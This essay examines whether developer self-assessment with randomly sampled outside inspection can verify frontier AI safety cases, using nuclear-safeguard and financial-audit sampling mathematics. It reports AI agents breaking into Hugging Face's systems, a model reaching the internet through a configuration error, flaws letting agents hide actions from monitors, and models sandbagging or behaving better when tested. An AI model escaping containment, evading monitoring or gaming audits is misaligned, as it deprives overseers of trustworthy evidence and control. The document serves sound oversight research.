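# Whether self-assessment plus sampled inspection can verify an AI developer's safety claims

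## Self-assessment, sampled inspection and the claims they are meant to verify

In self-assessment with sampled inspection, a company checks all of its own work against a set of requirements, formally declares the result, and opens part of that work to an outside inspector. Income tax is the most familiar example. Taxpayers compute what they owe, and the tax authority audits a small share of the returns. The arrangement saves labour when there is far more to check than inspectors can cover. It is a candidate for overseeing frontier AI developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems.

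Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already test their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour, and they publish some of the results. Outsiders can confirm little of this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication alone will not solve this, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They add that third parties are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Yet an outside body that repeated every assessment would need staff and computing power approaching those of the developer's own safety teams. The two-tier design is a compromise in which the developer still assesses everything (full self-certification) and an inspector checks some of it (sampled inspection).

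### The parts of a safety case

The developer certifies a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation used safety cases long before AI companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed using them for frontier AI, in both company self-regulation and government regulation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses the term for an argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate about frontier safety cases "nascent".

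A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is one checkable statement. Evidence is whatever the developer offers to support it, such as test results, logs or design documents. The argument explains why this evidence is enough for this claim. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), asks its inspectors to look for all three. *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for those inspectors, says the case belongs to the plant's operator because the operator carries the legal duty, and that it should serve the operator's own needs first while allowing for independent review. Safety cases are therefore normally self-assessed, even in an industry with a strong regulator. The guide also expects operators to point out where their own case is optimistic, uncertain or weak.

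In July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for reinforcement learning runs, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this type. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

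*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Wallstreetcn reporter 卜, describes the guidelines' three technical layers. Alignment training covers measures to keep a model from learning to cheat or misbehave, including reviews of the training data and repairs to faulty training environments. Containment covers the sandbox, the closed computing environment in which the agents work. Monitoring covers the systems that watch the agents and raise alerts, with an automatic pause if no one acknowledges a priority alert in time.

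OpenAI's guidelines are a specification rather than a finished case. One branch of a finished case would start with the claim that this training run is acceptably safe to continue and lead down to a narrower claim that the agents in the run cannot reach the live internet. The evidence for the narrower claim might be reports from red-teaming (deliberate attacks on the sandbox), which OpenAI wants its teams to carry out with checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of frontier models. The argument would then have to show that the attacking models were as capable as the model in the run, that they tried the routes this model could try, and that the sandbox they attacked had the same configuration as the one in use. Unless all three conditions hold, even genuine red-team reports don't support the claim. The third could realistically fail, since The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier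 AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access in September through a configuration error.

Claims that something does not exist, or absence claims, are harder to support than the one about the sandbox. Two examples are "the model has no hidden objective" and "training did not incentivize subversion". The second is one of four claims that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, agreed in November 2026 to assess at OpenAI. A developer can support an absence claim only with searches that found nothing, so a reader has to judge how good the searches were.

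OpenAI also specified who should challenge the case before training goes ahead. According to 卜, a second team member writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The company's internal oversight bodies may read the case, and auditors are to have enough access to check that it holds. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from internal use to release. Apart from the auditors, everyone who reviews or reads the case under this process works for OpenAI or sits on one of its boards.

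### The two-tier design, step by step

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer's safety case contains 400 claims. That number is plausible, since Anthropic, presenting sketches of what safety cases for its own future models might contain, said that a full one "could easily be hundreds of pages long". Of the 400 claims, 40 are critical, meaning that if one is false, the conclusion of the whole case may no longer hold. An example is the claim that agents cannot reach the live internet. Another 120 are major claims about safeguards that matter but are backed up by others, such as the claim that an unanswered priority alert pauses the run. The remaining 240 are routine, such as the claim that the transcripts of a certain run are in write-once storage.

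The developer first assesses all 400 claims and signs a declaration that they hold. If a claim turns out to be false, the inspector can hold the signatory to account. OpenAI's guidelines similarly make the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case.

Next the developer hands over the complete list of claims, which statisticians call the sampling frame. The inspector can sample only claims on this list, so the document's scope matters. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An inspector who sampled from a safety case with that scope would learn nothing about the model as customers use it, however many claims they sampled.

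The inspector then sorts the claims into strata, groups of similar claims, each with its own sampling rate. In the example the strata are the three grades, and the inspector would examine a larger share of the critical claims than of the routine ones. The inspector either assigns the grades or checks them, because a developer that graded its own claims could put an awkward one in a grade with a low sampling rate.

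The inspector selects claims at random within each stratum. The developer has to close the list and sign before the draw, and should not be able to predict its outcome. Random selection gives every claim in a stratum the same known probability of inspection, *n*/*N* if the inspector draws *n* claims out of *N*. Knowing this probability allows the inspector to draw conclusions about the claims that nobody inspected. An inspector may also use purposive selection, choosing claims by judgement or agreeing on them with the developer. This is often the better way to pursue a suspicion, but a clean result does not support statistical conclusions about the rest of the list. An inspector can use both methods, provided the two sets of results are kept separate.

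Examination comes next, and for a safety case it means more than confirming that a document exists. The inspector reads the evidence, repeats a test where possible, and asks whether the argument carries the reader from the evidence to the claim. A claim has a defect if it is false or if its evidence does not support it. Inspectors miss things, so the per-item detection probability, *q*, stands for the chance that an inspector who examines a defective claim recognises the defect. A given defect comes to light only if the draw includes the claim and the inspector then sees what is wrong with it:

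probability of finding a given defect = (*n*/*N*) × *q*

If the inspector examines 20 of the 40 critical claims and *q* is 0.6, the chance of discovering any one defective critical claim is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The overall detection probability, *D*, is the chance that the inspection finds at least one defect when defects exist. It depends on the number of defects and the sample sizes.

Last, the inspector acts on the findings. At a minimum, the developer corrects the defective claim. But a defect found in a random sample is also a sign of others outside it, so a sensible rule would have the inspector enlarge the sample in that stratum and withdraw acceptance of the whole declaration if the larger sample is also bad. Penalties may follow, and the prospect of them is meant to influence the developer long before any inspection.

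### What to draw the sample from

Claims are the natural unit to sample, but the inspector can also sample the records behind them. Each claim may depend on thousands of test records, and a claim about monitoring is only as reliable as the logs that support it. The volume of this material is already a practical problem. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that outside researchers investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in had so much to review that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they rated well below human researchers in judgement and reliability. One way to check what such agents report would be for people to read a random sample of the records carefully.

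An inspector could also pick model versions at random and check whether the certified claims still hold for them. A developer saves many checkpoints during training and may adjust a model repeatedly after release, so a safety case written for one version can be out of date for the next. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A regulator might also sample releases, inspecting some in full and accepting the developer's declaration for the rest, without announcing in advance which it will inspect. Sampling releases works only if there are enough of them, and if a bad one that escapes inspection does limited harm before the next sample is drawn.

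Sampling across developers makes much less sense. Tax authorities can audit one return in a hundred because there are millions of returns. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts "roughly five frontier labs". With five developers and one random inspection a year, each developer has an 80 per cent chance of escaping inspection that year, and the inspected company's results would be poor evidence about the other four, which have different models, staff and internal procedures. The saving is also small, since visiting all five costs only five times as much as visiting one. The paper suggests that, at this scale, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private assessor industry, which would first have to be built. The rest of the discussion therefore assumes that every frontier developer is inspected and that only the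 material examined at each one is chosen at random.

### How much the inspector can see

An inspector who has drawn a claim about the model's behaviour still needs something to examine. Four levels of access are worth keeping apart.

An inspector who has only documents can read the safety case and the evidence the developer attached to it. The inspector can find a missing test report, an arithmetic error or an argument that does not follow, but cannot examine the model independently.

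With black-box access, the inspector can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. This is roughly the access an ordinary customer has, and it lets the inspector repeat some tests and devise new ones.

Partial internal access covers a wide range of arrangements in which the developer shares some internal material and withholds the rest. For past outside tests, OpenAI gave some organisations versions of its models without the usual safety mitigations, and let others directly view the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Its November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors extend to selected checkpoints, training data and conversations with staff.

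White-box access means that the inspector can also examine the model's weights (the numerical parameters set by training) and its internal activations (the values it computes as it processes an input). It does not by itself give the inspector access to the company, so an inspector might have the weights and still know nothing about how the monitoring team handles alerts.

Where access stops, the inspector has to take the developer's word, usually in the form of an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that the inspector has not checked. For example, under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. The same report can contain both attested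 and checked facts, so readers need to know which are which. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research made this distinction in October 2026, after finding several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, and the two groups stated that they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reported.

### Honest error and concealment

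A claim can be defective in two ways, and an inspection that is good at finding one kind of defect may be poor at finding the other. In the first, the developer believes the claim but is mistaken. For example, one of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, and presumably OpenAI did not know about it. Where such errors occur is unrelated to where the inspector will look, and the developer has every reason to help because it wants to find them too. Random sampling therefore suits them well, and the main limit is *q*, whether the inspector has the skill and access to notice them.

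In the second case, the developer knows, or suspects, that the claim is false and arranges for the inspector not to find out. It can leave the claim off the list, word it so narrowly that it becomes true, or run a test ten times and file only the one good result. Omitting a claim shrinks the sampling frame, while selective evidence lowers *q* for the claims that matter most. A larger sample helps with neither. Other measures help somewhat, such as the tamper-proof storage of agent transcripts that OpenAI's guidelines recommend, which makes records harder to alter after the sample is drawn. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits, and auditors can rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the first level the peak of current practice.

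Inspecting AI differs from inspecting a tax return because the model itself may produce misleading evidence even when the developer is entirely sincere. A model that recognises a test can behave better than it would elsewhere, or it can sandbag, deliberately performing below its ability. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models notice that they are being tested. It has also said that access to the chain of thought allowed outside assessors to identify sandbagging they might otherwise have missed. To an inspector, such a case resembles concealment by the developer, but questioning the staff will not help.

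### What current rules contain

Nearly all existing rules for frontier developers include self-assessment. Fewer include outside inspection, and where they do, outsiders do not choose at random what to check.

| Regime | What the developer assesses itself | What outsiders may check |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, under a framework that the developer writes and publishes | No inspection tier |
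| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model evaluations, systemic risks and their mitigation | The model, where the Commission decides to evaluate it (enforceable since August 2026) |
| White House Accord of September 2026 (voluntary) | Internal controls, with a board committee | Review by an external auditor |

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature called it "very light-touch" and said it relies on transparency to secure safety and accountability. Developers must disclose how they use third-party assessors, but the law does not require them to give any assessor access. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in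 good faith. An honest and reasonable mistake in a self-assessment is therefore not a violation, but the state has no inspector responsible for determining whether a false statement was a mistake or concealment.

The EU AI Act goes further. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, must evaluate their models and mitigate the risks they find. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses the Californian and European duties in one document. Article 92 of the Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to request access through a programming interface or further technical means, including source code. This adds a second tier of inspection to self-assessment, potentially with deep access. But the Commission may use the power when the information it has requested from the provider is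 insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from its scientific panel. Selection on these grounds is purposive, so a provider that raises no suspicion may never be inspected, and the lack of an inspection is little evidence about whether its claims are true.

Six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mondaq, in *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026), described the signing as part of a federal vision that favors industry self-regulation over government oversight. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece drawing on work with AI whistleblowers, argued that recent firings at OpenAI expose the risks of that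 approach. OpenAI presents its November agreements with outside assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Apollo's part covers four named claims, which is again purposive selection.

California may still add a second tier of its own. It has already passed a law requiring independent child safety audits of companion chatbot operators, a much narrower field. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for further AI legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they include safety and security standards and ongoing oversight requirements for developers. These are still proposals, and SB 53 remains a disclosure law.

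## The case for random sampling: a few inspections can test a large self-assessment

Random selection has the strongest theoretical support of any part of the two-tier design, but the current rules leave it out. An inspector who checks 55 randomly chosen claims out of 400 can draw a conclusion about the other 345 and state how often the method would give a wrong answer.

### The chance of missing every defect

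Suppose that *d* of the *N* claims on the developer's list are defective, and that the inspector examines *n* different claims drawn at random. Assume for now that the inspector recognises every defect in the sample. The inspection then fails only if all *n* claims come from the *N* − *d* sound ones. Write C(*N*, *n*) for the number of ways to choose *n* items out of *N*. Of the C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, all equally likely, C(*N* − *d*, *n*) contain no defect, so

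chance of missing every defect = C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric probability of drawing zero defects. Following the defects one at a time gives the same result in a more usable form. The first defective claim stays out of the sample with probability (*N* − *n*)/*N*. If it does, *N* − *n* − 1 of the other *N* − 1 claims are also outside the sample, so the second defective claim stays out with probability (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on through all *d* of them:

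chance of missing every defect = (*N* − *n*)/*N* × (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *n* − *d* + 1)/(*N* − *d* + 1)

Finding one defect is enough to show that the declaration is wrong. If the inspector examines 40 of 400 claims at random, the probability of missing a single defect is 0.90. The probability of missing every defect falls to 0.81 if there are two and 0.12 if there are twenty.

An inspector planning a visit has the reverse problem, which is to find the *n* that keeps the chance of missing below some accepted level *b*. The factors in the product are 1 − *n*/*N*, 1 − *n*/(*N* − 1) and so on, and their denominators average *N* − (*d* − 1)/2. Using that average in every factor turns the product into a power:

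*b* ≈ (1 − *n*/(*N* − (*d* − 1)/2))^*d*

Solving for *n* and rounding up gives the sample size:

*n* = (1 − *b*^(1/*d*)) × (*N* − (*d* − 1)/2)

The table below gives the results for 400 claims and a 95 per cent chance of detection (*b* = 0.05). The formula matches the exact calculation in every row.

| Defective claims among 400 | Defect rate | Inspections needed | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
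| 1 | 0.25% | 380 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 311 | 78% |
| 4 | 1% | 211 | 53% |
| 8 | 2% | 124 | 31% |
| 12 | 3% | 88 | 22% |
| 20 | 5% | 55 | 14% |
| 40 | 10% | 28 | 7% |

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, uses a slightly simpler version. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) leaves out the correction for *d* and multiplies by *N* alone, which gives 56, 125 and 380 inspections for 20, 8 and 1 defects. This version errs towards too many inspections, but Krieger and Burr showed in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the excess is never more than three in cases relevant to safeguards.

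The number of inspections needed to detect a given *rate* of defects hardly depends on the length of the list. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which handles nuclear weapons material for the US government, uses exact tables from Wendelberger's *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, which cover up to 15,000 items. To detect a 5 per cent defect rate with 95 per cent probability, an inspector needs to check 45 items out of 100, 55 out of 400 and 59 out of 15,000. Wendelberger checked that 59 is still enough for ten million. If one item in twenty is bad, each draw has about a one-in-twenty chance of hitting a bad one, so 59 draws rarely all miss. Doubling a developer's safety case from 400 claims to 800 would add only two inspections.

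The saving disappears when the inspector is looking for a given number of defects rather than a given proportion. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of eight defects among 800 claims, the inspector must check 249 claims, twice as many as for eight among 400. If there is only one defect, the inspector must check 95 per cent of the list, however long it is. Random sampling is therefore good at exposing a self-assessment that is careless throughout, but it is a poor way to find one false claim in an otherwise careful document.

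The calculation also doesn't depend on how the defects arose or how good the self-assessment was. Because the inspector draws the sample at random, the probability of finding a defect is the same even if the defects all sit in one chapter or share a single cause. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) applies this to power grids. Grid operators have to know whether the loss of any one line would overload another. The full calculation for every line is slow, so they use a quick approximate screen and skip the cases it marks as safe. The paper simulated this on three public test grids, using a screen with its cut-off set on past data. Once conditions changed, between 50 and 86 per cent of the skipped cases on two of the grids were real overloads, against a limit of 15 per cent. Manoharan's method runs the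 full calculation on a fresh random sample each time and uses the results to decide how far to trust the screen. It stayed within the limit on all three grids and still avoided 29 to 75 per cent of the full calculations.

A developer's self-assessment plays the same role as the quick screen. If it is bad, the sample will tend to show that and the inspector will have to examine more, but the conclusion from the sample remains valid. The grid has one advantage, because Manoharan can treat the full calculation as the truth, whereas an inspector can misjudge a safety claim.

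### What a clean sample supports

Suppose the inspector examines 55 of the 400 claims and finds nothing wrong. If 20 or more claims were defective, a sample of this size would come up clean less than 5 per cent of the time. The inspector can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 20 claims are defective, though there could still be up to 19. The 95 per cent describes the method, since an inspector who always used it would wrongly clear a list with 20 or more defects at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular safety case has fewer than 20 defects, which also depends on what the inspector had reason to believe beforehand.

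For long lists, the rule of three gives a quick approximation. After *n* clean inspections, the defect rate is below 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. If a fraction *r* of the items is defective, *n* random draws all miss the defects with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 gives *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Thirty clean inspections therefore support a bound of 10 per cent, 60 a bound of 5 per cent, and 100 a bound of 3 per cent. Wendelberger's exact figures for very large populations are 29, 59 and 99. On a short list, the rule slightly overstates the bound. For 55 inspections from a list of 400, it gives 5.5 per cent, while the exact bound is just under 5 per cent.

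Under the rule, halving the bound doubles the number of clean inspections required, and a bound of one in a thousand takes 3,000. A safety case with 400 claims has too few for that, so inspectors could support such a strong statement about the claims only by examining all of them. But a developer may have millions of test records and transcripts, and inspecting a random sample of 3,000 of those is feasible.

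One defective claim among the 55 sampled weakens the bound from fewer than 20 defective claims to fewer than 32. The inspector may still prefer a plan that tolerates a few failures, as manufacturers do when they test components, but must set that number before drawing the sample. The international standards body ISO (2022) publishes two-stage plans for auditors in its standard 28596. The auditor takes a small first sample, stops if the result is clearly good or clearly bad, and otherwise draws a second. The plans can take account of earlier inspections and keep the expected number of examinations low.

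### More inspections where a defect would do more harm

A simple random sample gives the claim that agents cannot reach the live internet the same chance of inspection as the claim that certain transcripts are in write-once storage. Stratification removes this weakness. In the invented safety case of 40 critical, 120 major and 240 routine claims, the inspector might decide that no critical defect is tolerable, that five defective major claims would be serious, and that the routine claims would be unreliable as a group if a tenth of them were defective. With a 90 per cent chance of detection in the two lower grades, the sample size formula gives this plan:

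| Stratum | Claims | Inspected | Chance that a given claim is inspected | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 40 | 40 | 100% | No defects |
| Major | 120 | 44 | 37% | Fewer than 5 defects (90% confidence) |
| Routine | 240 | 21 | 9% | Fewer than 24 defects (90% confidence) |
| Total | 400 | 105 | | |

A simple random sample of 105 claims costs about the same but has only a 26 per cent chance of including any given critical claim. If exactly one critical claim is false, the simple sample will probably miss it, whereas the stratified inspection is certain to include it.

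The stratified plan is less likely than the simple random sample to catch defects among the routine claims. If ten of those claims are defective and everything else is sound, the stratified plan has a 61 per cent chance of drawing at least one of the ten, against 95 per cent for the simple random sample. That is a reasonable trade-off if a false routine claim does little damage, but not if someone has graded the claims carelessly.

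When a report combines several strata, the chance of an error somewhere in it grows. The inspector in the example makes two statements, each with 90 per cent confidence, and the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 19 per cent. The inspector can keep that chance below 10 per cent by raising the confidence level for each stratum to 95 per cent, which takes 54 major and 27 routine inspections and increases the total from 105 to 121.

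The inspector or a regulator has to decide how many defects are too many, because none of these formulas determines that. The five and the 24 are such choices, and the sample sizes follow from them. The choice is easier for nuclear inspectors, because the quantity they are looking for has a physical meaning.

### How nuclear inspectors draw their samples

A nuclear plant's operator keeps records of every item of nuclear material, and the state declares the items to the IAEA. These records and declarations are the self-assessment. Inspectors group similar items into strata, then draw a random sample from each stratum and measure it. The IAEA defines a defect as a statistically significant difference between the declared and measured amounts.

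The number of defects to look for, *d*, is the goal amount (the quantity of material whose diversion the inspection is meant to detect) divided by the average content of an item. This gives the smallest number of items a diverter would have to empty. For a store of 400 containers holding one kilogram each and a goal amount of eight kilograms, *d* is 8. The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, which it calls low, medium and high verification levels. Under its formula, the example needs 12, 34 or 101 measurements respectively. Even an agency guarding against nuclear weapons sometimes accepts a one-in-five chance that the sample will include a falsified item, though it also uses other safeguards, such as seals, cameras and checks on the plant's design.

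A diverter could instead remove a little from many containers. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, where most or all of the material is gone, from partial defects and from bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing. A diverter who took 10 per cent from each container would have to tamper with 80 of them to collect eight kilograms. Inspectors would then be much more likely to draw a falsified container. Twelve measurements would give them a 90 per cent chance of detection, but each would have to be accurate enough to reveal a 10 per cent shortfall. The IAEA therefore divides a sample among several methods and keeps the number of the most precise measurements as small as it can. A safety inspection could likewise use quick readings to expose claims with no evidence at all, and a few very thorough examinations to detect slight exaggeration across many claims.

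The agency's formula treats all items in a stratum as holding the same amount of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines the case where the amounts vary and a diverter empties as few containers as possible. The diverter would choose the fullest ones, so there could be fewer defects than the inspector planned for. Claims within one grade also differ in importance, and a developer with something to hide needs to falsify only the ones that matter to it.

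Los Alamos applies the same mathematics to its own stocks. At inventory time, the laboratory locks its accounting software for the affected areas so that nobody can enter a transaction, and then a program draws the items to measure. Staff check that every item outside one vault is present, and measure a random sample of the items that lack a tamper-indicating seal. Wendelberger's tables cover the US Department of Energy's three standards, all at 95 per cent confidence. The sample must be able to detect a defect rate of 3 per cent for the most tightly controlled category of material, 5 per cent for the next and 10 per cent for the remaining two. For 400 items, this means 88, 55 or 28 measurements. A safety inspection could similarly combine a quick check of everything with a slower check of a sample. Software could confirm that all 400 claims cite a document that exists, and people could examine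 the evidence for 105 of them.

### How financial auditors draw theirs

Company accounts are another self-assessment too large to check in full. The PCAOB, the US regulator for auditors of listed companies, defines audit sampling in its standard *AS 2315* as applying a procedure to fewer than all the items in an account balance or class of transactions to evaluate some characteristic of the whole. ISA 530 is the equivalent international standard. Both allow auditors to use statistical methods or professional judgement, and neither prescribes a particular technique. Two of the statistical techniques auditors use under these standards are relevant to safety claims.

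The first, discovery sampling, is the hypergeometric calculation under another name. The auditor chooses an alarming rate of deviation and takes a sample just large enough that it should contain at least one case if the true rate is that high. Auditors use it when a single case, such as a forged invoice or a payment that nobody approved, would change their view of the accounts. A false safety claim is often of this kind. Even if it is the only error among 400 claims, it matters mainly because it gives reason to doubt the people who signed the declaration.

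Monetary-unit sampling gives every dollar in the accounts, rather than every invoice, the same chance of selection. An invoice for $10,000 is therefore a hundred times as likely to enter the sample as one for $100. Suppose an auditor selects 60 dollars at even intervals from accounts worth $10 million, with a random starting point. The interval is about $167,000, so every invoice of that size or more is certain to be selected. If none of the selected invoices is overstated, the rule of three gives a bound of 5 per cent, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the total overstatement is below $500,000.

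Applied to a safety case, the method would weight claims by the harm a false one could do. If a critical claim counts 10, a major claim 3 and a routine claim 1, the invented list has a total weight of 1,000. An inspector who selects one unit of weight in every ten will reach all 40 critical claims and, on average, 36 major claims and 24 routine ones. That makes 100 inspections, distributed almost exactly as in the stratified plan. But these weights are matters of opinion, unlike the dollar amounts used in a financial audit. The method is also known to miss errors in the books, because an item recorded at too low a value is unlikely to be selected and a missing item cannot be selected at all. An inspector would likely miss a dangerous claim with a small weight for the same reason.

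Auditors do not consider sampling appropriate for everything. An earlier text of the US standard, from the PCAOB, justifies accepting some uncertainty when the cost and time of examining all the data outweigh the harm that a wrong conclusion could do. Otherwise, auditors have to examine everything. The same reasoning supports inspecting all 40 critical claims.

### Proposals for sampling AI developers' work

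Three papers from 2026 apply this kind of mathematics to AI, though none tests its method on a frontier developer's safety case. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) come closest to a working procedure in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They worry that AI systems now write most of the new code at the leading developers, and that staff approve work they no longer understand. An auditor would select a piece of research or engineering, such as a change to a training recipe, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from an AI system. If those people cannot, any release that depends on the work would stop until they can.

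Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many such audits it takes to find at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of detection | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

These figures follow from (1 − *r*)^*n*, the formula for long lists, and assume that auditors select at random and that failures are independent. Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a quarter a modest budget. That is enough if a quarter of the work would fail, but the chance of finding a failure falls to 58 per cent if 5 per cent of the work would fail, and to 16 per cent if 1 per cent would. Bodkin and colleagues accept that at low failure rates auditors must rely on warning signs to choose what to audit, but they recommend keeping part of the budget for random or stratified selection. Auditors may drop an audit that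 they chose by judgement if a first look is reassuring, but they must carry out every audit that the random draw selected. Dropping those too would gradually turn the random sample into one chosen by judgement.

A claim about how a model behaves covers a huge number of possible situations, and the model may fail much more often in a few of them than in the rest. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) treats compliance as a failure rate across the situations in which customers actually use a system, with an acceptable limit of 5 per cent. In one of its simulations, the system fails in 2 per cent of ordinary cases and in 15 per cent of cases from a subgroup that makes up 1 per cent of use. The average failure rate is 2.1 per cent, well within the limit. An audit of 400 randomly selected cases includes about four from the subgroup and passes the system with a probability of 85 per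 cent. An audit of 1,600 cases passes it almost every time, because a larger sample measures this average more precisely.

To have a good chance of confirming that a sound subgroup meets the 5 per cent limit, the auditor needs 312 cases from it. If the sample mirrors ordinary use, that takes 31,200 cases in total for a subgroup that makes up 1 per cent of use, and 1,560 for one that makes up 20 per cent. deVadoss concludes that the usual audit provides no evidence about a small subgroup. The calculations use invented data, but the same simple arithmetic would apply to any real system. The remedy is again stratification, since an auditor who can name the subgroup in advance can draw the 312 cases directly from it. Naming the subgroup is the hard part for frontier AI, because the dangerous cases may be requests of a kind nobody has thought to list. An auditor who defines the subgroup after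 seeing the failures can no longer rely on the formula.

One response is to let auditors choose cases by following their suspicions as they go, but standard significance tests are not valid for this. If an auditor keeps checking the results and stops when they seem conclusive, such a test will eventually indicate a problem even in a flawless system. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that stays valid however the auditor selects cases and whenever the auditor stops.

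The method works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the system performs below the required standard on some group of cases. Suppose the standard is 90 per cent correct answers and the auditor bets on 70 per cent. A wrong answer is three times as likely under the auditor's hypothesis (30 per cent against 10), so it triples the stake. A correct answer multiplies the stake by 70/90, or about 0.78. If the system meets the standard in every group, no betting strategy increases the stake on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. An auditor whose stake reaches 20 can therefore stop and report a failure at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For example, four wrong and five correct answers bring the stake to about 23.

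Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall, above the required 83 per cent, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58 to 100 per cent. An automated auditor that learned from each result focused on the weak categories and found the failure with fewer cases than the fixed sampling plans needed. In other experiments, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 cases.

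This would make purposive selection much more useful to an AI inspector, because a failure found by following a hunch would carry a proper error rate. A pass is weaker evidence. Zhou and colleagues prove that it shows the whole system is sound only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weakness that exists, and in their experiments auditors with weak strategies regularly passed systems that had one. A random sample gives a modest guarantee that does not depend on the inspector's ingenuity, so an inspector has reason to use both methods.

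### What the calculation takes for granted

The sample sizes so far assume that the list is complete. If 20 of the 400 claims are defective and the developer leaves off 12 of those, the list has 388 claims, eight of them defective. The chance that 55 inspections find at least one defect falls from 95 per cent to 71 per cent. If the developer leaves off all 20, it falls to zero. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with undeclared material and look for it by other methods, such as wiping surfaces in and around a plant and analysing the dust for traces of uranium and plutonium. Bodkin and colleagues' scheme has a rough equivalent for AI. Auditors would see the company's code repositories, experiments and allocation of computing power, and could compile their own list of work to sample from.

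The developer must also be unable to predict which claims will be drawn, or it could prepare only those for inspection. Finalising the list of claims before the draw prevents this only if the evidence is finalised too. When the sample consists of a model's actions, the model must not be able to tell which ones the auditor will examine. deVadoss proposes that the auditor choose the sample positions at random before the system is in use, publish an encrypted commitment to them, and reveal them afterwards. The system then cannot behave better on the selected cases, and the auditor cannot change the selection after seeing the results. His calculations suggest that a system with a true failure rate of 6 per cent, just over the limit, has a 0.2 per cent chance of wrongly passing this audit. If the system can always recognise the auditor's cases and fails 60 per cent less often on them, that chance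 rises to 74 per cent.

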